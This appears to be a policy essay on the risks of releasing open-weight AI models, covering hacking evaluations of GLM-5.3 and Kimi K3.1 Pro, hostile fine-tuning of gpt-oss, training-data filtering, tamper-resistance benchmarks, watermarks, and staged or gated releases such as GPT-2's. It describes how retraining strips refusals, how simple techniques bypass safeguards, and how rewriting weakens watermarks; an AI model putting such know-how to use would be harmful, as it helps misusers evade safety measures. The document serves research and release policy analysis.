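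In April, Anthropic had restricted its hacking-capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on 29 September, reports Anthropic's comparison of that model with Z.AI's GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), a difference that chance could easily explain. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the abilities available to malicious people, but added that defenders could benefit too. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so other tests are useful.

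The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking in an assessment published on 17 September, Fasano and colleagues report. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) covers a test by the security company Irregular, in which the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

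These results show that GLM-5.3 is capable, but comparing it with Mythos Preview can't measure marginal risk, because criminals could not get Mythos Preview. Their alternatives included GLM-5.2, which Z.AI had published in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model's hacking abilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model from February. A more useful comparison is with the model before GLM-5.3. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at developing attack code. That is a large improvement in two months over what people could already download.

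It is harder to establish how much harm followed. In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview and that there was "little public evidence that much has changed" more than a month after the release. He also claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. In his view, people who warned about open weights had made a testable prediction of crippling attacks, and that prediction would probably prove wrong.

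His observation counts against forecasts of immediate catastrophe. It is much weaker evidence that the release caused little harm, since five or six weeks is a short time and the developer has no record of how a downloaded model is used. We also can't infer from it what a leak in April would have done. Anthropic reports that the defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They had almost five months to work before GLM-5.3's weights appeared. A leak in April would have given criminals the same ability without that delay.

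A run of serious vulnerability announcements followed in October, including flaws in the programming language PHP and the software platform GitLab, along with a suspected theft of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from Binance. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he still largely stood by his position but was "nervous about it". He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for the expensive and turbulent period he expected, although he thought it suited people who, like him, had already expected difficulties. He admitted that he should have defined the word, and gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability but not disaster.

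The events of October don't settle the matter either. A vulnerability announcement often means that a defender found the flaw first, so the announcements alone don't show that anyone used GLM-5.3 to cause harm. To test the next forecast properly, its author would have to specify in advance what counts as harm, the date by which it should occur, and how to tell whether attackers used the model.

Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open models added little risk in the search for software flaws. They assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The assumption still held for defenders with access to the best closed models, but they were only months ahead.

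### How far the case carries over to fraud

None of these tests measured how well GLM-5.3 deceives people, and a model that is twice as good at writing attack code may be no better at writing scams. Researchers can check an exploit by running it on a test computer, but a scam works only if a person believes it and pays.

Few models that criminals could download in August matched GLM-5.3 at hacking, but many could already write a convincing letter. A new release therefore probably improves the quality of fraud less than it improves hacking, though it may still increase the amount of fraud. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes researchers' concern that GLM-5.2 made it cheaper to automate and personalise attacks, which would let each misuser send more messages.

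Hacking and fraud also overlap. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. As Lambert points out, an attacker would still have to get people to visit the site, and a phishing email is an obvious way to do that. A victim who would never send money to a stranger might still click a link. In that case the model raises the average loss per successful message, even if the emails are no more persuasive.

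## Testing and altering a model before its weights are published

Estimating how much risk a release adds requires knowing what misusers could do with the model. Developers of open-weight models have often tested the version they planned to publish by sending it harmful requests and reporting how often it refused. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this approach is flawed because a determined misuser will retrain the model before using it.

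Retraining a model can greatly change its test results. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. A copy that OpenAI retrained scored higher than the company's approximate score for human experts.

A hostile fine-tuning test therefore measures ability instead of refusals. If A is the set of alterations that a particular misuser could afford, and C(a) is how well the model performs a harmful task after alteration a, the developer wants to know:

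worst case = the highest C(a) for any a in A

Nobody can try every alteration, so a developer's best score is a lower limit on what an altered model can do. Someone with better data or more patience may get a higher one.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing it in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues at the company imagined a misuser who had skilled engineers, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models further until it almost never refused unsafe requests, without damaging its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, where it could use a web browser, and separately in hacking.

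The main comparison was with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already placed below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, and they added three Chinese open-weight models as a comparison with what people could already download.

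| Test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Solving problems in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
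| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Breaking into simulated networks | Both failed every time without hints | Not compared |

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four more biology tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability that was freely available.

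The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates how much gpt-oss adds, because OpenAI didn't retrain those models, and a malicious user could have retrained DeepSeek R1 too. But the researchers used fairly small training datasets and gave the model simple tools, so a well-funded group might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

Hacking practice barely improved the model. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as misjudging how long a command would take or abandoning a promising approach too soon. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer might accept that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably would not.

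These results apply to gpt-oss with the tools and training methods of 2025. The weights will stay in circulation while both improve, so a developer who relies on such a test should repeat it when better tools appear. The developer can no longer withdraw the model, but the new result would still help defenders and whoever decides about the next release.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High capability in either area. The test results contributed to the decision to publish. SecureBio provided some outside support for the biology results, but OpenAI itself judged that the risk was acceptable. The company kept the retrained copies private and described its training methods only in outline.

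### What a test for fraud would measure

OpenAI tested gpt-oss on biology and hacking because it regards them as possible sources of severe harm. The results don't show how much gpt-oss would help a fraudster or a propagandist.

Researchers testing for fraud could assume a misuser with much less money. The payments that Lin and colleagues traced to WormGPT totaled $28,325, which would not justify spending millions on retraining. In a realistic test, researchers might remove the model's refusals, train it briefly on scam letters and compare it with the best available open-weight model, altered in the same way. A government propaganda office has more money, so a test for influence operations should allow a larger budget.

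It is harder to decide what to measure, because only people can show whether a message deceives them. The phishing trials by Heiding and colleagues used consenting volunteers and harmless links, and a developer could do the same. It would need far more volunteers, though. To have a good chance (80 percent) of detecting a difference d between two click rates that average p, each group needs roughly this many people:

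n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

If people clicked on 54 percent of the older model's emails and 59 percent of the new one's, detecting that difference would take about 1,600 people per group. The 2024 trial had about 25 per group. Real scams succeed so rarely that comparing their success rates would require far larger groups. Distinguishing a rate of 3 in 10,000 from one of 2.9 in 10,000 would take about 47 million messages per group, and no ethics board would approve sending them.

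A developer can more easily measure the separate factors that make a model useful for fraud, including what each tailored message costs to produce, how many messages get past ordinary spam filters and how well the model writes in languages that few scammers speak. Investment and romance scams also require the model to keep up a false identity for weeks without contradicting itself, an ability that a test of single emails would miss.

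For propaganda, researchers could ask volunteers for their opinions before and after reading, though such a test leaves out the problem of finding readers.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

If testing reveals dangerous capabilities, a developer can keep the weights private or try to make the model less useful for harm. Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, where further training can uncover it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to stop a model from learning it. Their team came from the University of Oxford, Britain's AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, which had published GPT-J.

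Researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without documents related to biological threats. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. In the strictest version, the researchers removed all the flagged documents, about 8 percent of the main training data. In another version, a small model classified the flagged documents from the last stage of training, and the researchers restored the ones it labeled harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

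The researchers then asked each model biology questions that experts had written as a safe way to test for knowledge related to weapons. On the standard multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer was right 46 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder format that didn't show the choices together. On the harder format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

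The filtered models also withstood far more retraining than models with other safeguards. The researchers trained them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps (a step is one small adjustment of the weights), and the models' knowledge of the subject stayed below that of the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid a different safeguard. This resistance to retraining also helps well-meaning users, such as a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its notes and doesn't want to weaken the model's safeguards by accident.

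In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is a modest amount of retraining. Each round took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost around $100 assuming each chip rents for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a misuser would have more trouble finding good training material than paying for the computing. The deliberately harmless expert questions and documents they used reportedly cost over $200,000 to create.

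A more serious weakness of filtering is that the filtered models could still use information they hadn't learned when the researchers gave them a passage containing it. Adding another safeguard helped, but no combination withstood both retraining and supplied documents. The models were also small, had no chat training and were tested mostly on multiple-choice questions, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work on a leading model.

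The team published the models and the filtering code, but not the documents it had removed. Other researchers can study the effect of filtering without those documents, and publishing them would have saved malicious users the work of collecting them.

Removing only part of the relevant material from training data may achieve little. OpenAI cut several biology collections in the training data for gpt-oss by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained on the full collections, and found that gpt-oss's biology knowledge was about what they would have expected without the cut.

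### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried removing data from the training of a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability rose during the later stages of training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general data and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

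Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test, in which a model must exploit recently announced flaws in real software such as Linux. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, a version trained with the security data solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the release version solved 81 percent, and the older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent.

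The removal therefore doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. The model still scored 47.7 points higher than its predecessor, K3, which is about five sixths of the 57.2 points it would have gained without the removal. Someone who downloaded K3.1 Pro instead of K3 still got a far better hacking tool. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had already found K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June.

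The cut probably had less effect than in *Deep Ignorance* for two reasons. First, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with more training, so removing data at this stage could not erase what K3 had already learned. Second, much of hacking is programming. A model that can find and repair a fault in a large program has most of what it needs to exploit one, whereas knowing how to program doesn't teach it virology.

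AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with hosted models, which it considered stronger. It also reported a score of 85.7 percent for a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek, which would mean that K3.1 Pro added little to what the strongest open-weight models could already do.

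Later tests make this harder to accept. In December, the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's restricted June model, Mythos 5, on a new set of simulated company networks. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) adds that K3.1 Pro took over one small network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, and that each success cost about $42. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not have to alter it.

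The simulated networks had no human defenders, so the results don't show that K3.1 Pro could break into a well-guarded company. Other hosted models also remained ahead, so Moonshot can still say that it did not extend the overall frontier. But as with GLM-5.3, the relevant comparison for most criminals is with the models they could already download, and K3.1 Pro outperformed all of those on this test.

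Moonshot's figures also cover only the model as released. They don't measure how quickly someone could restore the missing skill by retraining the model on security material, which is plentiful and public because defenders need it. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect old software, but the 9.5-point drop affects those organisations too.

### Why persuasion is harder to remove

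Two teams filtered toxic and harmful text out of their training data, but the resulting models sometimes resisted misuse less well than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of the filtered models and found no consistent protection against retraining either. They suspect this is because removing data works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies.

Persuasive writing looks much more like a tendency than a fact. A model can learn to create urgency from advertisements, to win trust from novels and to ask for money from charity appeals, so it would keep these skills even if the developer deleted every known scam letter from the training data. Deleting everything that resembles a scam letter would also remove much ordinary business correspondence, since a false invoice is made to look like a real one, and the model would then write bad emails for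 all its users.

A fraudster can also easily supply whatever the model lacks. A filtered biology model needs a technical document that may be hard to find, but a model that has never seen a romance scam needs only an example or a few sentences of explanation. Nobody has run the *Deep Ignorance* experiment on fraud, so this argument rests on how the method works, though a contrary result would be surprising.

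Filtering the training data could still remove narrower material that a fraudster might want, such as leaked personal details or specialist knowledge of how a particular payment system checks its customers. Jin and colleagues did something similar when they masked email addresses and phone numbers in DarkBERT's training text. To limit a model's ability to write fraudulent messages, a developer has to rely on other measures.

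### Training meant to resist retraining

Some researchers try to make a model's refusals harder to remove. During development, they might simulate hostile retraining and reward the model for continuing to refuse, or disrupt its internal processing of harmful requests. If this worked, it would be a better defense against fraud than removing training data, because the model could still write fluently but refuse to write a scam.

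Training models to resist tampering has not worked well so far. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of a Llama 3 model that other teams had trained to resist tampering. They tried nine kinds of alteration on each model and searched for the most effective settings. Another model then scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were.

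The researchers counted an alteration only if the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than a tenth. Otherwise, they might have counted alterations that made a model agree to everything but left it too damaged to help anyone. Even with this limit, at least one alteration raised every model's harm score above 0.74, including the scores of the five specially trained versions.

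Developers of these defences had reported much better results. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers often claim their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, while in other teams' tests the best withstood several hundred. A team that invents a defence usually tests it against the alterations it had in mind, but a misuser can try others and needs only one to work.

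The Carnegie Mellon defence has the same problem. It is meant to resist direct editing of the weights, but someone could still remove refusals by fine-tuning the model. Such defences may still discourage people who would try one free tool and give up. But a developer shouldn't rely on them to justify publishing a model that would otherwise be too dangerous, and any hostile fine-tuning test should use the model with its defences in place.

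*TamperBench* covered safeguards that rely on refusal, so its results aren't evidence against removing training data. The two methods fail in different ways, and a developer worried about both weapons and scams could use them together, though the protection against scams would be weaker.

### Watermarks and detectors

A developer can also try to make misuse easier to spot afterwards. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the software that runs the model slightly favours one half. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. If a text has T words and g of them are favoured, the strength of the evidence is:

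z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

Ordinary writing should contain about as many favoured words as others, which gives a z near zero. A watermarked text of 200 words with 130 favoured words would have a z of about 4.2, which would happen by chance in only about one in 90,000 human-written texts.

Rewriting weakens the pattern. If somebody replaces half the words without regard to the key, the expected number of favoured words drops to 115 and z to 2.1. About one human-written text in 60 would score that high. An email provider that blocked messages at this level would also block about 17,000 of every million genuine ones.

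Watermarks are hard to detect in short messages, even if nobody rewrites them. The phishing emails that most often got past the spam filter in *Malla* averaged 67 words. At the same rate of favoured words, z would be about 2.5, a score that roughly one genuine email in 140 would reach by chance. Watermarks therefore suit long propaganda articles better than scam emails.

In this design, the software that chooses the words adds the watermark, so anyone who runs an open-weight model with different software gets text without it. A developer can instead train the model to produce the watermark itself. The watermark is then part of the weights, but further training can weaken it. Either way, it mostly marks text from people who aren't trying to evade detection.

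A detector looks for unintended signs of machine writing. It needs no cooperation from the person running the model, which makes it more useful against downloaded copies. But a detector trained on the published model's text may miss a retrained copy that writes in another style. The CopyCop study suggests that some resemblance survives retraining, but the resemblance was too general to identify the source. Having another model or a person rewrite the text would weaken it further.

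Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would make a poor fraud filter. It would have missed about half of the April 2025 spam that Hao and colleagues examined, and it would also have blocked messages from honest people who use a chatbot to polish their letters. Detectors are more useful as one signal among several, or for research, where error rates too high for an email service may be acceptable.

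A developer who builds a detector also has to decide whether to publish it, since spammers could test their messages against it. To avoid this, the developer can share it privately with large email providers and social media companies, and update it as altered copies of the model appear. Teachers, journalists and small websites would then go without it.

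## Choosing between full, staged, gated and no release

A developer can publish a detector, keep it private, or share it only with a limited group, such as large email providers. Developers have similar choices for checkpoints, datasets and tools. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options for AI systems in six levels, based on systems announced between 2018 and 2022. At two of these levels, the model stays on the developer's computers, and people use it either through a web page or through an API, which lets their own programs send it requests.

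| Form of release | What outsiders can check | What misusers can do | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Only the examples and test results the developer shows them | Nothing, unless somebody steals the model | Yes, by opening the model later |
| Staged | The versions published so far | Use and retrain those versions | It can cancel the next stage but not recall earlier ones |
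| Hosted on a web page | Answers to questions they type in | Misuse the answers until the developer notices | Yes, by closing accounts or the whole service |
| Hosted with an API | Thousands of answers, and sometimes the effects of fine-tuning | The same, but faster and on a larger scale | Yes, as above |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not everything that went into them | Run and retrain the model in private | No |
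| Fully open | The weights, training data and code | The same, and rebuild the model with changes | No |

Staged release differs from the other options because it describes timing rather than a kind of access. The staged release of GPT-2 ended with a model that anyone could download. Leaks can cut the stages short. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and somebody leaked the weights 12 days later, before the company had published them.

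Solaiman treats gating as separate from the choice between hosting a model and offering it for download, since a developer can limit either to approved people. Gating works much better for hosted models, because the developer can close an account but can't take back a file. Researchers may pass files to colleagues or share their logins. In early 2023, Meta sent its first Llama model only to researchers who had applied for it, and within about a week the weights were on public download sites. Solaiman still considers gated downloads a useful but unreliable barrier.

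### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, was trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and could continue almost any opening for several paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) estimates that GPT-2 wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and notes that it sometimes described fires burning under water.

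OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing, so it published only a much smaller version, along with a paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. OpenAI called this an experiment and acknowledged that some researchers could build their own copy. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give everyone else time to discuss the consequences.

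| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | About 250,000 sample texts per model and setting, and part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | A progress report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's writing |

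From May, OpenAI also shared the larger versions privately with outside researchers, eventually forming partnerships with four institutions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the agreement. A partner could use the model only for approved research and could not pass it on. It had to update OpenAI every four weeks and send it any paper 30 days before submitting the paper to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds. The partner's liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was "significantly limited".

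In August, OpenAI reported a Cornell University study in which 72 percent of one group found news stories by GPT-2 credible when a person had picked the best outputs, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A later study selected the outputs automatically. Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away. They rated the credibility of the 355-million-parameter version 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to publish the full model.

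By November, however, the baseline for that comparison was a model that OpenAI itself had published in August. The full model gained 0.19 points over the August model but 0.84 over the May version. Any staged release divides its marginal risk into small steps, so a team should also compare each version with what was public before the first stage.

The Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism and extremism trained GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and found that it quickly learned to write consistent propaganda for each ideology. An existing detector caught only a small share of this text, but it could still help investigators because it hardly ever flagged human writing. If it flags even 1 or 2 percent of the posts from a network of accounts, investigators have good reason to suspect the network is using a model. The other partners, the universities of Oregon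 and Texas, studied GPT-2's biases and how detectable its text remained after fine-tuning.

OpenAI's detector recognised text from the full model with about 95 percent accuracy, which is too low for automatic blocking. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and the detector correctly classifies 95 percent of each kind. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones. OpenAI thought a working system would need to be right at least 99.9 percent of the time.

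Meanwhile, OpenAI watched forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly by people with little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. On 5 November it released the full model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then, other organisations had published larger models, but OpenAI finished the staged release to give future developers a full example to learn from.

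### Was the caution justified?

Many language researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. The Gradient published an open letter that asked OpenAI to release the full model and compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which people had learned to live with because everyone knew what it could do. Anima Anandkumar, a research director at Nvidia, said there was no evidence that GPT-2 could do what OpenAI feared. By November the warning had become something of a joke, and The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) called the model "spooky".

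In *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a Gradient article replying to the open letter, Eric Zelikman defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2. He worried less about long fake articles than about short comments, which GPT-2 wrote well enough to fake public support for almost any cause. The comparison with Photoshop didn't persuade him because, he argued, people rely far more on written and spoken language than on pictures to communicate. He also thought researchers should practise such decisions on a model with limited risks before they faced a more dangerous one.

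Zelikman conceded that the governments and large companies with most to gain from GPT-2 could build their own. Others could too. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model of the same size and planned to publish it, but decided not to after talking to other researchers. He wrote in *Addendum*, his evaluation of the model, that it performed significantly worse than the original. *OpenGPT-2* reports that Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University built their own version for about $50,000 of cloud computing. They published it, and argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being difficult to replicate.

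Their success is good evidence that the delay could not have kept GPT-2 from a determined group with money. It is weaker evidence that the delay failed to keep the model from scammers, few of whom would have spent $50,000 on a model that made errors such as describing fires under water. OpenAI similarly expected its staged release to affect mainly people with low or moderate skills and resources.

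The lack of visible misuse doesn't settle the argument over staged release. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, the delay may have helped, or skilled groups may have used the model without discussing it on public forums, which OpenAI acknowledged it couldn't rule out. The staged release did produce the partners' studies and better detectors before the full model was public, but most researchers had to wait nine months for that model or use a copy.

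Staged release also assumes that people who would misuse the large model would bother to misuse the small one, and that somebody would notice. GPT-2's release didn't really test this. If the assumption is wrong, watching the small model isn't informative, since a weak model may pass through every early stage without incident simply because it is weak.

### Grover and the case for releasing a fake-news writer

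*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) gave evidence for the Grover team's claim that defenders need a generator to study. Grover writes a news article to match a headline, publication, date and author. Given an anti-vaccine headline and the name of a newspaper, it writes an article in that newspaper's style. Human raters scored existing propaganda at 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness and Grover's versions of it at 2.42.

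"Defending Against Neural Fake News" based its argument for releasing Grover on a detection test. The researchers trained several models to tell Grover's articles from human ones, giving each model 5,000 examples of Grover's writing. A detector built from Grover itself was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the best of the other models.

Part of the explanation is that software usually stops a language model from choosing very unlikely words, which would make the text incoherent. At each step it might keep only the likeliest words, which together account for a share p of the probability. People have no such limit. If the model's probabilities match human writing, the chance that a person's text of n words stays within the limit by accident is:

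chance = pⁿ

With p at 0.96, only about 1.7 percent of 100-word human texts would avoid every word the generator excludes, whereas Grover's text always does. A detector can use this difference only if it can roughly predict which words the generator would have excluded. Grover predicts them well because it was trained on the same articles in the same way as the generator.

The GPT-2 research weakens the case for releasing the generator itself. Solaiman and colleagues found that a detector based on RoBERTa, a model that isn't designed to write text, beat a similarly sized detector based on GPT-2. Training the RoBERTa detector took many samples of GPT-2's writing, but OpenAI could supply those without publishing the full model. However, defenders who have the weights can fine-tune the model as someone misusing it would and prepare for the result, while a fixed set of samples becomes outdated.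 After OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one simple detector fell from at least 83 percent to 76 percent.

Zellers and colleagues also pointed out that Grover would be easy to copy. Collecting the articles cost $10,000 and training the largest version cost $25,000. These figures are a strong reason to doubt that secrecy would stop a government, but, as with GPT-2, a much weaker reason to doubt that it would stop ordinary scammers. The team was more cautious than its argument suggests. It did not publish the larger versions when it announced Grover in May 2019, and gave researchers access first.

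### Lending a model instead of handing it over

For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI instead kept the weights private and let customers use the model through an API. It later explained that it did this partly because selling access would help pay for its research. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) developed this approach into a general method. A model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use, and a developer can let people use the tool in limited ways without giving them the information.

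Structured access requires two kinds of control. Controls on use determine who may use the model and for what. For GPT-3, OpenAI considered keyword extraction generally safe, banned spam, and judged more sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. Controls on modification prevent users from getting round those rules by retraining or rebuilding the model. For example, a limit on the number of requests makes it harder to collect enough answers to train an imitation.

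Shevlane argues that withholding selected pieces of a release is a poor substitute for structured access. Microsoft researchers published the weights of a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. This didn't limit the chatbot to harmless uses, since users who couldn't replace the missing code couldn't use it at all, and those who found a replacement online had the whole chatbot. Shevlane doesn't count GPT-2 as structured access either, because its smaller versions were worse at everything, not just at fake news, and users could retrain them.

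Scammers and propagandists have still misused hosted models such as ChatGPT and Claude. The owner has to recognise misuse before it can act, and OpenAI admitted that it took longer to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it. But each discovery lets the owner improve the controls for all users at once.

Hosting also limits research, but Shevlane suggests that outsiders could still study the model's inner workings by sending the developer a program to run and getting back the results. A small laboratory may find even basic hosting expensive. Renting one chip continuously at an assumed $2 an hour costs about $17,500 a year, and somebody has to maintain the service and watch for abuse. The laboratory can avoid most of the rental cost by switching the model on only when researchers have booked time. Shevlane proposes a shared hosting site where experts would decide who gets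 access to which model.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the head start

Anthropic limited access much more strictly in 2026. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from general sale because of its hacking ability (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Selected defenders could use it through Project Glasswing, which Anthropic describes as a way to give them "a head start" (*Project Glasswing*). The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike.

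Claude Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepted the case for giving the software industry time to prepare. Anthropic later estimated that its scans of open-source code alone were on course to uncover nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws.

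One of those flaws was in wolfSSL, software that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections. Mythos Preview built an attack that would have let a criminal forge certificates, the digital documents that prove a website belongs to its owner. Someone visiting a fake bank site would have seen nothing wrong. Repairing the flaw could prevent this kind of fraud, which advice about spotting phishing could not.

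The head start lasted a little over four months if it ended when Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, or almost five if it ended when the company published the weights. Anthropic had expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, so at least one arrived early. Still, the head start fell within the gap of four to seven months that the AI Security Institute had measured. A developer who restricts a model today should probably plan for a delay of that length rather than permanent secrecy.

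Z.AI used the two weeks between its announcement and the release of the weights as a gated stage. Axios reported that the company gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Two weeks is enough to find some serious problems in a model, but it gives everyone else very little time to fix their software.

It is also unclear how much the defenders gained from their months with Mythos Preview. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without such models, and that the security company Aisle claimed to outperform Mythos in several tests. If so, early access was less valuable, but attackers would also have gained less from a full release. Finding a flaw also protects nobody until the software's maker fixes it and users install the fix. Chmura expected attacks on known but unfixed flaws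 to increase, so the number of flaws fixed before August would measure success better than the number found.

### Cheaper measures for small teams

A university group usually can't screen customers and monitor a service as Anthropic does, but it can require people to request approval before they download a model. Hugging Face lets publishers approve these requests automatically or by hand. Automatic approval takes no staff time and produces a list of names, but anyone can get in by inventing a name. Manual checks stop more people, but at 20 minutes each, checking 300 applicants would take 100 hours. Somebody also has to keep answering requests after the student who built the model has left.

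For riskier material, a team can share copies only with people who sign an agreement, as S2W might do for applicants who want DarkBERT. Negotiation is the main cost. OpenAI described its talks with prospective GPT-2 partners as extensive, although other teams can now adapt its template. Every additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. If each of n recipients has an independent chance q of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is:

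chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each recipient independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking a file, the risk of a leak is about 4 percent with four recipients and 63 percent with 100. An agreement with recipients therefore protects a file best when few people need it. A team sharing a dataset can trace a leak by adding a few invented records to each copy, different for every recipient. This won't recover leaked data, but it makes recipients more careful.

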